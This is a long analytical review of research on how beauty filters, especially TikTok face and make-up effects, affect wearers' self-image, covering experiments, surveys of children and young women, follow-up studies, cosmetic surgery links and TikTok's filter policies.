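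Few experiments have put a filter on the viewer's own face. Soman, Mishra and Chakladar (2026), in *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, searched two research databases for studies since 2021 on how people respond to digitally altered versions of themselves. Of 624 records, including duplicates, eight studies met their criteria. Only two of the eight compared people whose faces had a beauty filter with a randomly chosen group without one. The only study of TikTok was a survey.

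### Three ways a filter could affect its wearer

After a minute of seeing themselves with a slimmer face and smoother skin, people may find their real face disappointing. This contrast effect should widen self-discrepancy. *Beauty Filters in Self-Perception* (2025), a paper in the philosophy journal *Topoi*, describes people viewing beautified versions of themselves as looking into "AI-curated distorted mirrors". The filtered face might be harder to dismiss than a model's because it is recognisably the wearer's own and so seems attainable.

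The harm might instead come from watching oneself, whatever the filter does. The psychologists Shelley Duval and Robert Wicklund proposed in 1972 that turning people's attention to themselves makes them compare themselves with their own standards, often unfavourably. A phone's front camera directs people's attention to themselves even with no filter on, and it could also encourage self-objectification.

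Or people may simply enjoy looking good, in which case a filter should lift their mood.

| Explanation | With a flattering filter | With a plain mirror or a colour filter |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with a better version | People rate their real looks lower or raise their ideal | Little change |
| Watching oneself | More self-objectification | About the same increase |
| Lift in mood | People feel more attractive | Little change |

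These explanations can all be true of the same person. Someone might feel attractive while the filter is on and plain a minute after turning it off, so the timing of the researcher's questions matters a good deal.

### A slimming filter and a blue tint

Makenzie Schroeder, a doctoral student at the University of Missouri, became interested in filters after seeing a TikTok video in which a woman digitally shrank her body, called the result her ideal and said it motivated her to lose weight. *Social self-comparison* (Dolan, 2025) describes the online experiment Schroeder then ran with Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz. The 187 participants, 156 of them women, were 19 to 66 years old, with an average age of 36.

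Sixty-three people put a face-slimming filter from the app Snow on their own image, 79 watched a video of someone else using it, and 45 used a filter that only tinted their own image blue. They then answered questions about their looks, their weight and their views of fat people. One statement they had to agree or disagree with was "If I could look just the way I wish, I would be much happier" (Reynolds, 2025, *Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others*).

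The people who wore the slimming filter made the most comparisons, more than those who watched someone else wear it. They also had more of these unhappy thoughts, a stronger wish to lose weight, more self-objectification and a wider gap between their current and ideal body size.

Their anti-fat attitudes were 11% stronger, according to Reynolds, but a percentage means little on a questionnaire scale because it depends on the number the scale starts from. A rise in the average from 2.7 to 3.0 on a scale that starts at 1 would be 11%, but if the same answers were scored from 0, the rise would be from 1.7 to 2.0, or 18%. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the answers would avoid this problem. With groups of 63 and 45, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations between the slimming filter and the blue tint, so it could easily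 have missed smaller ones.

The blue tint is a good control for the effect of watching oneself, because both the tint and slimming groups saw their own face on a screen. Any difference between them should come from the slimming. The comparison with the video group is harder to interpret, because those 79 people saw someone else's face and only watched. Dolan reports that the slimming group preferred their filtered image more than either of the other groups did, although the video group had no filtered image of themselves.

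Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz explain most of their results by mediation, meaning that the filter changed one thing, which then changed another. The size of such an indirect effect is a product:

indirect effect = a × b

Here a is the filter's effect on the intermediate step, such as how much people compare themselves, and b is how strongly that step is associated with the outcome. If the slimming filter raises comparison by 1 point, and people who compare themselves 1 point more score 0.3 points higher on wanting to lose weight, the indirect effect is 0.3 points. Random assignment supports a causal reading of a but not of b. People who already wanted to lose weight may have studied the slimmer face more closely, which would produce the same b even if comparison had no effect on wanting to lose weight.

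The details don't fit a simple contrast very well either. In Soman and colleagues' tables, comparison accounts for part of the filter's effect on self-objectification, the wish to lose weight and anti-fat attitudes. It doesn't account for the wider gap between current and ideal body size, the outcome a contrast most directly predicts. The dysmorphic thoughts account for all the outcomes. But agreeing that you would be happier if you looked the way you wished is more or less reporting a gap between your real and ideal looks, so it isn't surprising that the answers correlate. Body size may also have been the wrong thing to ask about, since the filter slims only the face.

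The experiment suggests that people agree more with some dysmorphic statements just after using a slimming filter. It does not support Schroeder's stronger claim to Dolan that these filters can trigger body dysmorphia, a preoccupation with flaws that other people barely notice.

The random assignment is also open to some doubt. If everyone had an equal chance of joining each group, sizes as uneven as 63, 79 and 45 would occur only about one time in a hundred. The researchers may have made the groups unequal on purpose. But they excluded people who used the wrong filter, and if more people left or failed to follow the instructions in one group than in another, the remaining groups might have differed from the start. Soman and colleagues found no explicit check that the groups were alike beforehand.

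### Virtual make-up and self-esteem

*Augmented self* (Javornik, Marder and colleagues, 2021) reports three laboratory experiments with a filter that added foundation, mascara, eyeshadow and lipstick. Women first filled in a questionnaire on appearance self-esteem, their general feeling about their looks. About five days later they came in without make-up and looked at themselves on a tablet that either applied the filter or acted as an ordinary mirror. They then rated how attractive they were and how attractive they would ideally like to be, and the researchers subtracted the first rating from the second.

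| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 111 women, Britain | 76 women, Norway | 123 women, Britain |
| Task | Study and describe one's face | Look at oneself | Choose a lipstick and eyeshadow |
| Gap, high self-esteem | Wider with the filter | No significant change | Wider, but only indirectly |
| Gap, low self-esteem | No significant change | Narrower with the filter | No significant change |

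On average, the filter made no significant difference to the gap in the second and third experiments, but this isn't good evidence that it had no effect. The second experiment had only about 38 women in each group, so a difference would have had to be roughly 0.64 standard deviations for there to be an 80% chance of detecting it. Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average, and Javornik and colleagues had predicted such reactions. They expected confident women to have a firm idea of how they look and resist an altered version, and less confident women to welcome it as a chance to change.

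Each of the first two experiments found half of this result. In the first, the filter significantly widened the gap between actual and ideal ratings for women who scored above 4.55 for appearance self-esteem, about 45 of the 80 who used either mirror. It lowered their rating of their actual looks but did not change their ideal. It also significantly raised the actual rating of women with self-esteem below 2.38, but only four women scored that low.

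In the second experiment, the 26 or so least confident women had a narrower gap between how attractive they felt and their ideal because they lowered their ideal. They felt no more attractive than similar women with a plain mirror.

The two results look contradictory, but they are compatible if the filter's effect on the gap rises with self-esteem in both experiments and the starting point differs:

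effect on the gap = a + b × self-esteem

Suppose, using invented values, that b is 0.6 in both experiments and a is −2 in the first and −3 in the second. In the first, the filter narrows the gap by 0.2 points for a woman whose self-esteem is 3 and widens it by 1.6 for a woman whose self-esteem is 6. In the second, it narrows the gap by 1.2 points for the less confident woman and widens it by 0.6 for the more confident one. A small experiment might detect only the larger change in each case. The difference between confident and unconfident women is therefore the finding that repeats, and whether a filter helps or harms overall remains open.

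Javornik and colleagues suggest that the starting point moved because the task was different. Asking women to describe their faces in detail draws attention to their actual appearance, while the second experiment only asked them to look. However, in the second experiment the tablet stayed beside the computer while the women answered the questions. Those with the filter could still see their made-up faces, so they may not have gone back to seeing their bare faces, which is when a contrast should hurt most.

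This also makes it unclear which face the women were rating. In the third experiment, confident women thought the filtered image was further from their ideal than women with a plain mirror thought their own reflection was, so the filter had not improved their looks in their eyes. Comparing their real face with a look they disliked should have raised their opinion of the real face, but the women who found the image further from their ideal rated their actual looks lower. They may have been rating the face on the tablet, including the make-up.

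The third experiment has the same weakness as the slimming study, because the wider gap for confident women appears only as an indirect effect. The filter changed how close the image was to their ideal, and a closer match was associated with a smaller gap. Random assignment doesn't establish whether the closer match caused the smaller gap.

The indirect effect seemed weaker, though still present, when women could choose their make-up. For each extra point of self-esteem, the indirect widening grew by 0.37 points with the fixed look and 0.20 points with the adjustable one. The ranges of uncertainty overlap heavily, so this difference may be due to chance.

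### Do people accept the filtered face as their own?

People can feel flattered or disappointed by a filter only if they see the face on the screen as in some way their own. In *Mirror, Mirror on My Phone* (2021), participants saw their own faces with several filters, which changed the size or position of the eyes, the shape of the face or the angle of the eyebrows, or added virtual glasses. They rated the personality, emotion, appeal and intelligence that each altered face conveyed.

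The filters differed from one another much as earlier research on other people's faces would suggest. According to Riccio and colleagues, people read the altered traits in themselves as they would in others. The halo effect may therefore extend to one's own filtered face, although participants were judging what the picture conveyed, which isn't the same as feeling more intelligent.

Deforming the face also lowered people's "credence" in their image, meaning how much they believed in it. A very strong filter might have less influence on self-image than a moderate one, because the wearer can dismiss it as a joke. If so, the subtlety that made Bold Glamour convincing could also increase its effect on self-image. Schroeder, however, expects that filters more exaggerated than the fairly subtle one in her experiment could have stronger effects. Nobody has settled the question by giving people the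 same filter at several strengths and then asking about their real faces.

People seem to identify with an altered body as long as it resembles theirs. In another experiment from the review by Soman and colleagues, 60 people saw virtual humans whose weight could change by up to 35%. They identified more with a virtual human made from a scan of their own body than with a generic one, and judged its weight more accurately.

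### Is it enough just to see oneself?

A third group in the first make-up experiment used no mirror and described their faces from memory. If watching oneself widened the gap between actual and ideal attractiveness, these women should have had a smaller gap than the women with a plain mirror. Javornik and colleagues found no significant difference, and all three groups reported similar levels of self-awareness. But the women without a mirror were also thinking hard about their faces, which may have had a similar effect. The experiment didn't measure self-objectification, so it didn't test the most direct prediction.

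Sinlapanuntakul and Zachry (2025), whose work also appears in the review, tested the effect of covering the face. They had 32 students and recent graduates each play collaborative games on two video calls, appearing as themselves in one and in the other as a Memoji, Apple's cartoon head that copies the user's expressions. The order of the calls varied, and participants filled in a self-esteem questionnaire after each.

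Participants' self-esteem was 1.05 standard deviations higher with the cartoon, a very large effect, and they said they felt less self-conscious. Looking prettier probably wasn't the main reason, since 21 of the 32 had designed the cartoon to look like their actual selves and only eight like their ideal.

This supports the idea that seeing one's own face is a burden in itself, but doesn't prove it. The cartoon also hid each person's face from the other three people in the call, and relief from their gaze could explain the result just as well. The cartoon calls ran on FaceTime and the ordinary video calls on Zoom, and the novelty of a Memoji may have made the cartoon calls more fun. Letting people see their own cartoon while the others saw their real face would separate relief from seeing oneself from relief from being seen.

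In the slimming experiment, the blue-tint group reported less self-objectification than the group with the slimming filter. Both groups watched themselves, so watching may have increased self-objectification in both, but it can't explain the difference between them. The evidence so far suggests that a flattering filter can cause some harm beyond that of an ordinary camera, probably through comparison. The harm of the camera itself still seems mostly unmeasured.

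### Short-term benefits

Some people do feel better, as the Chinese women in Amy Niu's 2019 experiment did after seeing edited photographs of themselves. They didn't know the photographs were edited, which may explain the result. A woman who believes the picture is accurate has no reason to contrast it with her real face and may conclude that she looks better than she thought. TikTok users who pick an effect themselves know that the face on the screen isn't quite theirs.

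*Magic Mirror, Magic Mirror, Am I Attractive* (Niu, 2021), a dissertation on virtual makeovers among Chinese college women, treats a person's own enhanced image as something to compare oneself with. People who see a more attractive version of themselves can conclude that they fall short of it or that they are already close to it. The same filter could lead to either conclusion, depending on how achievable the new face seems.

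Javornik and colleagues also cite Javornik and Pizzetti (2017), which found that seeing oneself in a virtual make-up mirror can increase self-esteem. Another possible benefit is the narrower gap between actual and ideal looks among less confident women in Norway, though the mood explanation doesn't fit this result well. A better mood should have made them feel more attractive, but their rating of their actual looks didn't change. The gap narrowed only because they lowered their ideal. This could be a relief for someone who feels far from her ideal, though it is unknown whether the change lasted beyond the session.

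The clearest positive result came from the third make-up experiment, where women who could try different colours on their own faces rated their enjoyment at 5.40, against 4.28 for those with a plain mirror, a difference of about 0.84 standard deviations. Women with a fixed filter rated their enjoyment at 4.48, hardly more than the mirror group, so the enjoyment came mostly from playing with the colours and not from seeing a made-up face. The less confident women also became more willing to imagine new versions of themselves when they used the filter. Neither result shows that the women liked their own faces more.

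In *How AR Filters Impact People's Self-Image*, written for a wider audience, Javornik, Marder and colleagues (2021) warn that virtual try-on can significantly harm psychological wellbeing. Their experiments support a narrower warning, since the main outcome was how attractive the women thought they were. They also measured self-compassion, a tolerant attitude towards one's own flaws, in a further study of 184 women, but all of the women used the make-up filter, so there was no comparison group. Soman and colleagues suggest that filters may indirectly increase self-compassion, but this suggestion depends on the same study and is equally uncertain.

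### A few minutes with one filter

Nearly all the women in the make-up experiments were roughly in their twenties, and most were students. The slimming experiment had older participants, but 153 of the 187 were white and only 31 were not women, so it had too few men and people of colour to show whether they react differently. Its youngest participant was 19, and none of the experiments shows how a 13-year-old would respond. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 articles on TikTok, eating disorders and body image, found the same reliance on unrepresentative samples of young women.

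The experiments are also too small to show who benefits and who suffers, which now looks like the most important question. Detecting an average effect of half a standard deviation takes about 126 people in two equal groups. If each group were split in half by self-esteem, it would take about 500 people to detect a difference of that size between the reactions of confident and unconfident people. The make-up experiments compared around 80 women at a time.

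Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted to find. To prevent this, Javornik and colleagues told the women that the research was about how thinking of faces affects the processing of words, gave them crossword puzzles to support the story, and asked about self-esteem days in advance. In the slimming experiment, people put on a filter that narrowed their face and then answered questions about wanting to lose weight. They could easily have seen the connection, while the people with the blue tint had no such clue. Some of the difference between the two groups could reflect participants trying to please the researchers.

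All these experiments measured reactions to one session, while someone who uses TikTok daily may put on a filter hundreds of times. With repeated use, the disappointment could fade as people get used to it, or it could grow as the filtered face starts to look normal. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning regular users either to give up beauty filters for a few weeks or to carry on using them. They would have to measure how people felt about their bare faces before, during and after those weeks, preferably with the filter off.

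## Young users outside the laboratory: surveys, follow-up studies and interviews

The experiments that put filters on people's own faces tested adults, usually in a single session. Researchers have to question children and teenagers to learn how they use filters in daily life, and question them again later to learn what the habit does over time. Claire Pescott of the University of South Wales notes in *Me, my selfie and I*, her doctoral thesis on 10- and 11-year-olds, that there is little research of any kind with the youngest users. Most platforms set a minimum age of 13, but Pescott (2020) writes in *‘I wish I was wearing a filter right now’* that many eight- to 12-year-olds are already heavy users of apps such as Instagram and Snapchat.

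### Dog ears and flawless skin

Pescott held eight focus groups with British children in their last year of primary school. She showed them photographs of people using Snapchat filters and asked how these people looked different from real life, and why anyone would use the filters. She reports in The Conversation that the boys said they used filters for fun and preferred dog ears and huge tongues that would "make people laugh". The girls used them to look better and get likes and comments. One girl liked filters because they hid her birthmark. Another, Mia, said they covered up spots and bruises and made "your skin tone better".

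Girls in seven of the eight groups commented that filters "make you look prettier", according to the University of South Wales' *Social media use of tweens*. One girl's remark was enough for a group to be counted, so this doesn't mean that seven in eight girls felt this way. The children also answered in front of their classmates, where a boy might not admit to using a filter to hide his spots. This could make the difference between boys and girls look larger than it is.

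A girl named Karen made a collage of her face with one half unfiltered, which "makes her sad", and the other half filtered and happy. She also said that people who try to make themselves look beautiful may end up disappointed. In the experiments with adults, the lift in mood and the later disappointment are separate explanations, but Karen seems to have expected both.

### How common are filters?

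The most quoted figure for young adults comes from Rosalind Gill's 2021 report on 175 women and nonbinary people in the UK. In *We are overwhelmed, we feel bombarded*, Lines (2021) reports that 90% of the women used a filter or edited their photos before posting, for example to even out their skin, reshape their nose or whiten their teeth. The 90% therefore includes women who edited their photos without using a filter.

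Gill (2022) explains in *Being watched and feeling judged on social media* that participants volunteered, and that anyone aged 18 to 30 and living in the UK could join. People who already worried about their photographs may have been keener to take part. In a random sample of 175, a figure of 90% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but that margin accounts only for chance, not for self-selection. The survey also took place in 2020, when the pandemic had moved much of social life online. It shows that filtering and editing were normal among these participants, but it can't establish a rate for all young British women, and it didn't include teenagers under 18. Marghitu and O'Meara nevertheless apply the figure more broadly, citing the report for "up to 90 percent of women who post selfies online" without giving an age or country.

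Gill's interviews help explain why people filter their pictures. The women felt they had to look perfect in photos without seeming edited. They expected even close friends to zoom in on their pictures and perhaps take screenshots to pick apart. A filter as realistic as Bold Glamour would suit someone under that pressure, although the interviews ended almost two years before its release.

In a 2020 survey by Girlguiding, the British girls' organisation, a third of girls said they wouldn't post a selfie without a filter, and 39% were upset that they couldn't look the way they do online, as reported in Happiful's *Third of girls won't post selfies without filter*. According to the article, this leads 80% to consider changing their appearance. But if the 39% and the 80% both refer to all the girls surveyed, at least 41% had considered a change without being upset in this way, so the upset can't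 be the whole explanation.

### Following teenagers over time

A single survey can show that unhappy teenagers use more filters, but not whether the unhappiness or the filter use came first. Two studies that followed teenagers over time found less than one might expect.

The follow-up study closer to filters is in *Reel life*, a thesis from Macquarie University in Australia. It measured how much adolescents retouched their selfies, along with other selfie habits, and how worried they were about their weight and shape two years later. Neither predicted the other. In the thesis's one-time survey of adults, however, both men and women who retouched more were less satisfied with their bodies. The two samples differ in age, which limits the comparison, but the results show how a link in a one-off survey can fail to appear in a follow-up.

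Kvardova, Machackova and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Beauty Standards on Social Media*, surveyed 2,500 Czech 11- to 16-year-olds up to three times, six months apart. They asked how much the teenagers, and the people they followed, posted or liked content about having a lean or muscular body. They then compared each teenager's activity with that teenager's own usual level. For example, if a girl's activity is normally 2 on a five-point scale, the comparison tests whether she becomes less happy with her body after a period at 3. Differences between teenagers in their usual activity don't affect the result.

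When teenagers were more active than usual, they were not more dissatisfied with their bodies six months later. Teenagers who were more active than others were not more dissatisfied on average either (the correlation was −0.02), although they compared themselves more with people they saw online.

This is good evidence against a large, lasting effect of body-related content, but only indirect evidence about beauty filters. The questions about dissatisfaction covered the figure, thighs, abdomen, hips and buttocks, but not the face. An effect that fades within days would have disappeared long before the next questionnaire. Only 1,102 of the 2,500 teenagers completed the third questionnaire.

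NewsLab describes a study of 767 students aged 12 to 19 at four Chinese schools. Kvardova and colleagues note that those who looked at more selfies were less satisfied with their faces. Among 639 American students in the last two years of high school, well-being was unrelated to how often they posted selfies, but those who cared more about their appearance in the selfies had more depressive symptoms (Winston Center's *Caring about appearance in selfies associated with higher depressive symptoms in teens*). If filters work the same way, how much teenagers care about their appearance when using them may matter more than how often they use them.

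### Does anxiety lead to filters, or filters to anxiety?

The most direct follow-up study of beauty filters is *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 339 women aged 18 to 35 twice, six months apart. All regularly used the Chinese platforms Weibo, Xiaohongshu or Douyin. They rated 14 statements about appearance anxiety, the worry that others will judge one's looks, and five about filters, such as "I always use beauty or filter functions before posting selfies or photos of myself".

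The researchers used a cross-lagged design, which predicts each later score from both earlier ones:

later anxiety = a × earlier anxiety + b × earlier filter use

later filter use = c × earlier filter use + d × earlier anxiety

The cross-lagged paths are b and d. A positive b means that among women who started out equally anxious, those who used filters more were more anxious six months later. A positive d means that among women who started out with the same filter habits, the more anxious ones later used filters more. The table gives the paths in standard deviations. Ma and colleagues also adjusted for age, education and body mass index, but the values for a and c are approximate and come from the study's published correlations, without these adjustments.

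| Path | Strength | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier filter use to later anxiety (b) | 0.45 | 0.34 to 0.55 |
| Earlier anxiety to later filter use (d) | 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.37 |
| Earlier anxiety to later anxiety (a) | about 0.26 | – |
| Earlier filter use to later filter use (c) | about 0.45 | – |

Filter use and anxiety each clearly predicted later levels of the other. Among women who were equally anxious at the start, those who scored 1.2 points higher on the five-point filter scale tended to score about half a point higher on anxiety six months later. An extra point of anxiety went with about a third of a point more filter use later. The link from filter use to later anxiety looks stronger, but the researchers didn't formally test the difference and advise caution in comparing the two.

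The correlations behind b are strange, though. Earlier filter use had a correlation of 0.57 with later anxiety, 0.47 is the figure for earlier anxiety, and the two earlier scores had a correlation of 0.46 with each other. Removing the part of the first link that runs through earlier anxiety gives:

b = (0.57 − 0.46 × 0.47) / (1 − 0.46²) ≈ 0.45

A woman's filter use predicted her later anxiety better than her earlier anxiety did. Normally, earlier scores on a reliable questionnaire are the best predictor of later scores.

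One explanation is that filters have a strong effect. Another is that filter habits reflect a lasting insecurity that a single anxiety score can miss. For example, two women might both score 3 for anxiety in January. One always scores 3. The other usually scores 4 but is having a good month, and she uses filters heavily because she is usually insecure. By July she is back at 4, a rise that her filter use predicted but did not cause.

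To deal with this problem, researchers need to estimate each person's usual level, which Kvardova and colleagues did with three rounds of questions. Ma and colleagues had only two rounds, so they had to assume how much of the difference between women was permanent. They tried 25%, 40% and 55%, and both paths remained positive and significant each time. This is reassuring, but they acknowledge that it can't show that a woman becomes more anxious after using filters more than usual. They also didn't measure depression, self-esteem or perfectionism, any of which could affect both anxiety and filter use.

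The study also casts some doubt on the popular remedy of teaching girls that filtered looks don't represent reality, which Pescott recommends doing through open discussions. Ma and colleagues measured how well women already understood this, and found no reliable evidence that knowing it weakened the link between anxiety about looks and fear of other people's judgement. In an unplanned further analysis, this fear predicted later filter use among women with high media literacy but not among those with low. Ma and colleagues suggest that someone who knows how much everyone else edits may feel more exposed without a filter. Gill's participants were also skilled at spotting edited pictures and still felt they had to live up to them. But all these women were adults, and a 10-year-old may have more to learn from such a discussion.

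### What a single survey can't show

Follow-up studies are rare. None of the eight studies listed in Soman and colleagues' October 2026 review followed people's filter use over months, and four relied wholly or partly on one-off surveys. The review accepted research on adolescents, but none of the eight studies focused on them.

One of the eight, by Garg and colleagues (2026), illustrates how a one-off survey can seem to prove more than it does. They surveyed 468 people in India who used AI beauty filters, 293 of them women, and later 312 users of the photo app BeautyPlus. In their model, the wish to look like one's ideal self leads to filter use, which leads to a worse body image, fear of being judged and lower self-esteem about appearance. The path coefficients from filter use to these three outcomes were 0.65, 0.39 and 0.25 respectively, all highly significant.

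Researchers choose the direction of the arrows in such a model based on their theory. If two standardised measurements taken at the same time have a correlation of 0.65, the slope is 0.65 whichever one is the cause. The Indian survey's results would therefore look much the same if poor body image led people to use filters, a direction the Chinese follow-up also supports. Since everyone in the survey used filters, it can't show whether users feel worse than non-users.

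A second survey in the review is more useful because it separates kinds of filter. Caravelli and colleagues (2025) asked 340 students at San Diego State University, with an average age of 20, about the filters they used on TikTok. Students who used more appearance-improving filters were more concerned about their bodies and less satisfied with their faces. The same was true of "goofy" filters, but that link was no longer significant when the researchers accounted for both kinds together. Pescott's schoolchildren described roughly the same division. The findings suggest that total time spent on filters is the wrong thing to measure.

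### Cosmetic surgery and body dysmorphic disorder

Cosmetic doctors have reported patients who want to look like their own filtered pictures. This is called "Snapchat dysmorphia", and *The Impact of Social Media on Health Behaviors, a Systematic Review* describes it as a possible trigger for body dysmorphic disorder. The reports show that such patients exist, but they leave out filter users who don't want surgery. If 80% of a clinic's young patients used filters, that would suggest a link only if fewer than 80% of other young people did.

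A national survey in Saudi Arabia found that people who often took selfies and used filters on Instagram and Snapchat were more concerned about their bodies and more accepting of cosmetic surgery (*The association between use of social media and the development of body dysmorphic disorder*). The researchers write that concern about their bodies makes people more accepting of surgery, but someone already considering surgery might also use filters to preview the result.

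Accepting cosmetic surgery isn't necessarily a sign of unhappiness. *TikTok activity linked to young women's views on body image* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey of 424 American women aged 18 to 32. Those who commented more on other people's looks were more open to surgery, but they also appreciated their own bodies more. The survey didn't ask about filters.

Advertising could be part of the explanation. Gill's participants regularly saw adverts for lip fillers, teeth whitening and surgery on their phones, and one 21-year-old said of them, "Once you look, you will never be allowed to forget." If a woman edits her nose with a filter and then sees adverts for nose surgery, her interest in surgery may come from the filter, the adverts or both. For children, the question is more often about skin. Revealing Reality's *Over a decade of Children’s Media Lives*, a report on a long-running British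 study, raises but does not answer the question of whether some girls now want their real faces to look like their filtered photos.

The evidence on body dysmorphic disorder itself is weaker still. In the San Diego survey, 18% of students passed the cutoff for a probable case of this disorder or an eating disorder. This figure covers the whole sample, so it doesn't show that filters raised the risk. Passing the cutoff also isn't a diagnosis. If 5% of the students had one of these disorders, and the questionnaire identified 90% of them but also flagged 14% of everyone else, it would flag about 18% in total. About three-quarters of those flagged wouldn't have either disorder.

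### Boys and ethnic minority teenagers

Boys may use filters differently from girls but be no less affected by how they look online. Kvardova and colleagues found no significant difference between girls and boys in how appearance activity and body dissatisfaction influenced each other, and they cite earlier research on 11- to 17-year-olds with a similar result. However, boys' ideals tend to be about muscle, which a face filter can't add. A sensible next step would be to ask boys privately whether they ever use a filter to hide acne or sharpen their jaw.

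There is much less evidence on ethnic minority teenagers. The women of colour in Gill's research said they rarely saw anyone like themselves in the media, but they were adults. Amira Adawe's accounts of girls whose filters lightened their skin come from her workshops, not a survey. Studies from China and India don't fill the gap, because a Chinese woman in Nanjing belongs to the majority there. *Mirror, Mirror, Am I Beautiful?* cites evidence that Chinese women see a larger gap between their actual and ideal bodies than American women do, but we can't infer from this how a Chinese American 14-year-old feels about a filter that narrows her nose. By "better" skin tone, Mia could have meant more even or lighter skin, and researchers surveying teenagers would need to ask which.

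### People who say filters help them

Among adults who use filters, self-acceptance varies with their reasons for using them. In 2022, Javornik and colleagues surveyed 536 people in the UK who had used an Instagram face filter in the past month. Those who used filters more to present an ideal self accepted themselves less (−0.27 on a standardised scale). Those who used them more to show their true self, or to try out a different one, accepted themselves slightly more (about 0.15 for both). Soman and colleagues point out that everyone in the survey used filters, so it can't show whether using a filter is better or worse than not using one. People who already accept themselves may also be more willing to play with their appearance.

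Trying out a different self can matter a great deal to transgender and nonbinary people. Marghitu and O'Meara describe "gender euphoria", the pleasure of seeing one's appearance fit one's gender, which a filter can offer without the cost of make-up or medical treatment. They also discuss a TikTok video by the comedian Ely Kreimendahl, a feminine-looking lesbian who joked that Bold Glamour had given her a "gender crisis" because it made her look like a drag queen. Some other women found the same experience upsetting because they felt the filter drew attention to masculine features they hadn't noticed before.

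These examples come from a close reading of selected public videos, so they show that such benefits occur but not how often. Public videos may also miss much of this use. In a survey of 48 people in five countries, which Marghitu and O'Meara cite, respondents mostly kept their use of filters that change a face's apparent gender private or shared the results with family and friends. Larger surveys can still include too few people from small groups to compare. Caravelli and colleagues left five nonbinary students out of their TikTok analysis for this reason.

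## TikTok's rules, its filter menu and the limit for under-18s

When TikTok opened Effect House to everyone in April 2022, it told creators not to make effects that promote colourism, depict cosmetic surgery "such as lip fillers", or encourage people to scrutinise someone's appearance (TikTok, 2022). Doh and colleagues (2025) summarised the rules as a ban on filters that promote unattainable beauty ideals.

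TikTok's guidance for creators in March 2026 sounds more like advice. *Filtered femininity* (Hurme, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Turku in Finland, reports that TikTok encourages creators to test effects on different skin tones and avoid harmful stereotypes. It also asks them not to alter natural features in ways that could reinforce unhealthy beauty standards. TikTok acknowledges in the guidance that effects can "draw attention to certain body features" or "alter them to be thinner".

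"Unattainable" is a difficult standard to apply. Surgery can narrow a nose and injected filler can enlarge lips, so a filter that does either shows a face that some people could pay to have. But nobody has skin without pores, so the rule, taken literally, would apply to skin smoothing, which looks like the mildest change, more readily than to a reshaped nose.

The rule on surgery is narrow too. A filter that enlarges the lips imitates the result of filler but doesn't depict the injection, so a reviewer could reasonably approve it. TikTok's *Update to Cosmetic Surgery Policy (March 2026)* (2026) now lets clinics in the United States and Canada apply to advertise cosmetic surgery. They must aim the adverts at a suitable age group, disclose the risks and leave out before-and-after images. These advertising rules don't apply to beauty filters, although a filter gives people something close to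 a before-and-after image of their own face.

### Fifty-nine filters on one face

Hurme opened a new TikTok account with 1999 as the year of birth and tried all 101 effects in the camera's "Beauty" tab on one face, Hurme's own. Hurme set aside 42 that added objects, distorted the face for a joke or replaced it, and described the other 59 in detail.

| Visible change | Filters (of 59) | Share |
|---|---|---|
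| Smoother or brighter skin | 56 | 95% |
| Added make-up | 43 | 73% |
| Slimmer face, jaw or chin | 41 | 69% |
| Narrower or lifted nose | 40 | 68% |
| Fuller or reshaped lips | 39 | 66% |
| Larger, lifted or recoloured eyes, or added lashes | 37 | 63% |

The share of filters that smoothed skin is high partly because smooth skin was among Hurme's criteria for a beauty filter, along with make-up and reshaping. But a filter could qualify with make-up alone, so the finding that about two-thirds also narrowed or lifted the nose is informative.

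Hurme also counts 56 filters that erase signs of age. Smoothing the skin usually removes wrinkles, so this isn't a separate finding. None of the 59 filters was designed to make an older face look attractive, which is stronger evidence about age.

Trying filters by hand is a good way to survey a menu. A person with a phone can get through dozens, while the Bold Glamour audit needed 208 photographs and a lot of software to examine one. Hand inspection also catches misleading names, which pixel measurements would miss. For example, a filter called "No filter - foxy eyes" enlarged the lips, narrowed the nose and slimmed the face and jaw.

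The eye can't reliably measure these changes. Many of the filters add contouring, so some of the 40 narrower noses may only look narrower because of the make-up. Small changes are also easy to miss, particularly after trying fifty similar filters.

It also matters that only one person did the judging. Suppose a second person had tried the same filters and also found that 40 of the 59 narrowed the nose. Two people who ticked 40 filters at random would still agree on a good many of them:

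chance agreement = (40/59)² + (19/59)² ≈ 0.56

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two judges agreed on 47 filters, or 80%, kappa would be about 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa for Hurme's categories is unknown because there was no second judge.

The thesis's biggest limitation is that it relies mainly on one face. Hurme writes that the filters apply the same enhancements whatever a person's racialised features, and describes the resulting look as Eurocentric. One face can't establish the first claim, and Hurme acknowledges that the thesis doesn't analyse how a filter affects different faces. A separate test applied seven filters to a photograph of a light-skinned Black woman in her fifties or sixties, but it doesn't compare groups. The second claim has the same problem as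 the Bold Glamour audit, because Hurme treats fuller lips and "fox eyes" as features borrowed from other groups to serve a white ideal. Many of the filters also followed Korean and other East Asian fashions, such as *aegyo-sal*, a slight fullness under the eyes. Hurme considers these blended with Eurocentric features, though pale skin and a small face are also East Asian ideals with their own history.

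The thesis is most trustworthy where readers could check it in the app. It lists the filters, their makers and, often, their number of uses, so mistakes are fairly easy to find. For example, Hurme counts three filters called "natural" in the text, but the appendix has at least four entries with that name, perhaps because one is a duplicate. A slip like this hardly affects the main result. The thesis adds little evidence for its conclusions about race and about how filters affect women's view of themselves, which rest mostly on earlier literature.

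TikTok's filter menu can change over time. The "Trending" tab on Hurme's account didn't feature beauty filters prominently at first, but TikTok began recommending them there after the tests. Someone with a different age, country or history on the app might see a different selection.

### Few makers and shared templates

One creator, with about 509,000 followers, made 17 of the filters Hurme found. These filters change the face in nearly identical ways, and several are named after Bratz dolls, which have large eyes and full lips. If all 17 were among the 59 beauty filters, this creator made 29% of them.

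Creators often start from the same material. Effect House offers 228 ready-made "full makeup" looks, according to Hurme. TikTok's in-app editor lets people make effects on a phone, using templates and more than 2,000 assets. Two creators who start from the same preset will probably make similar filters, even if their tastes differ.

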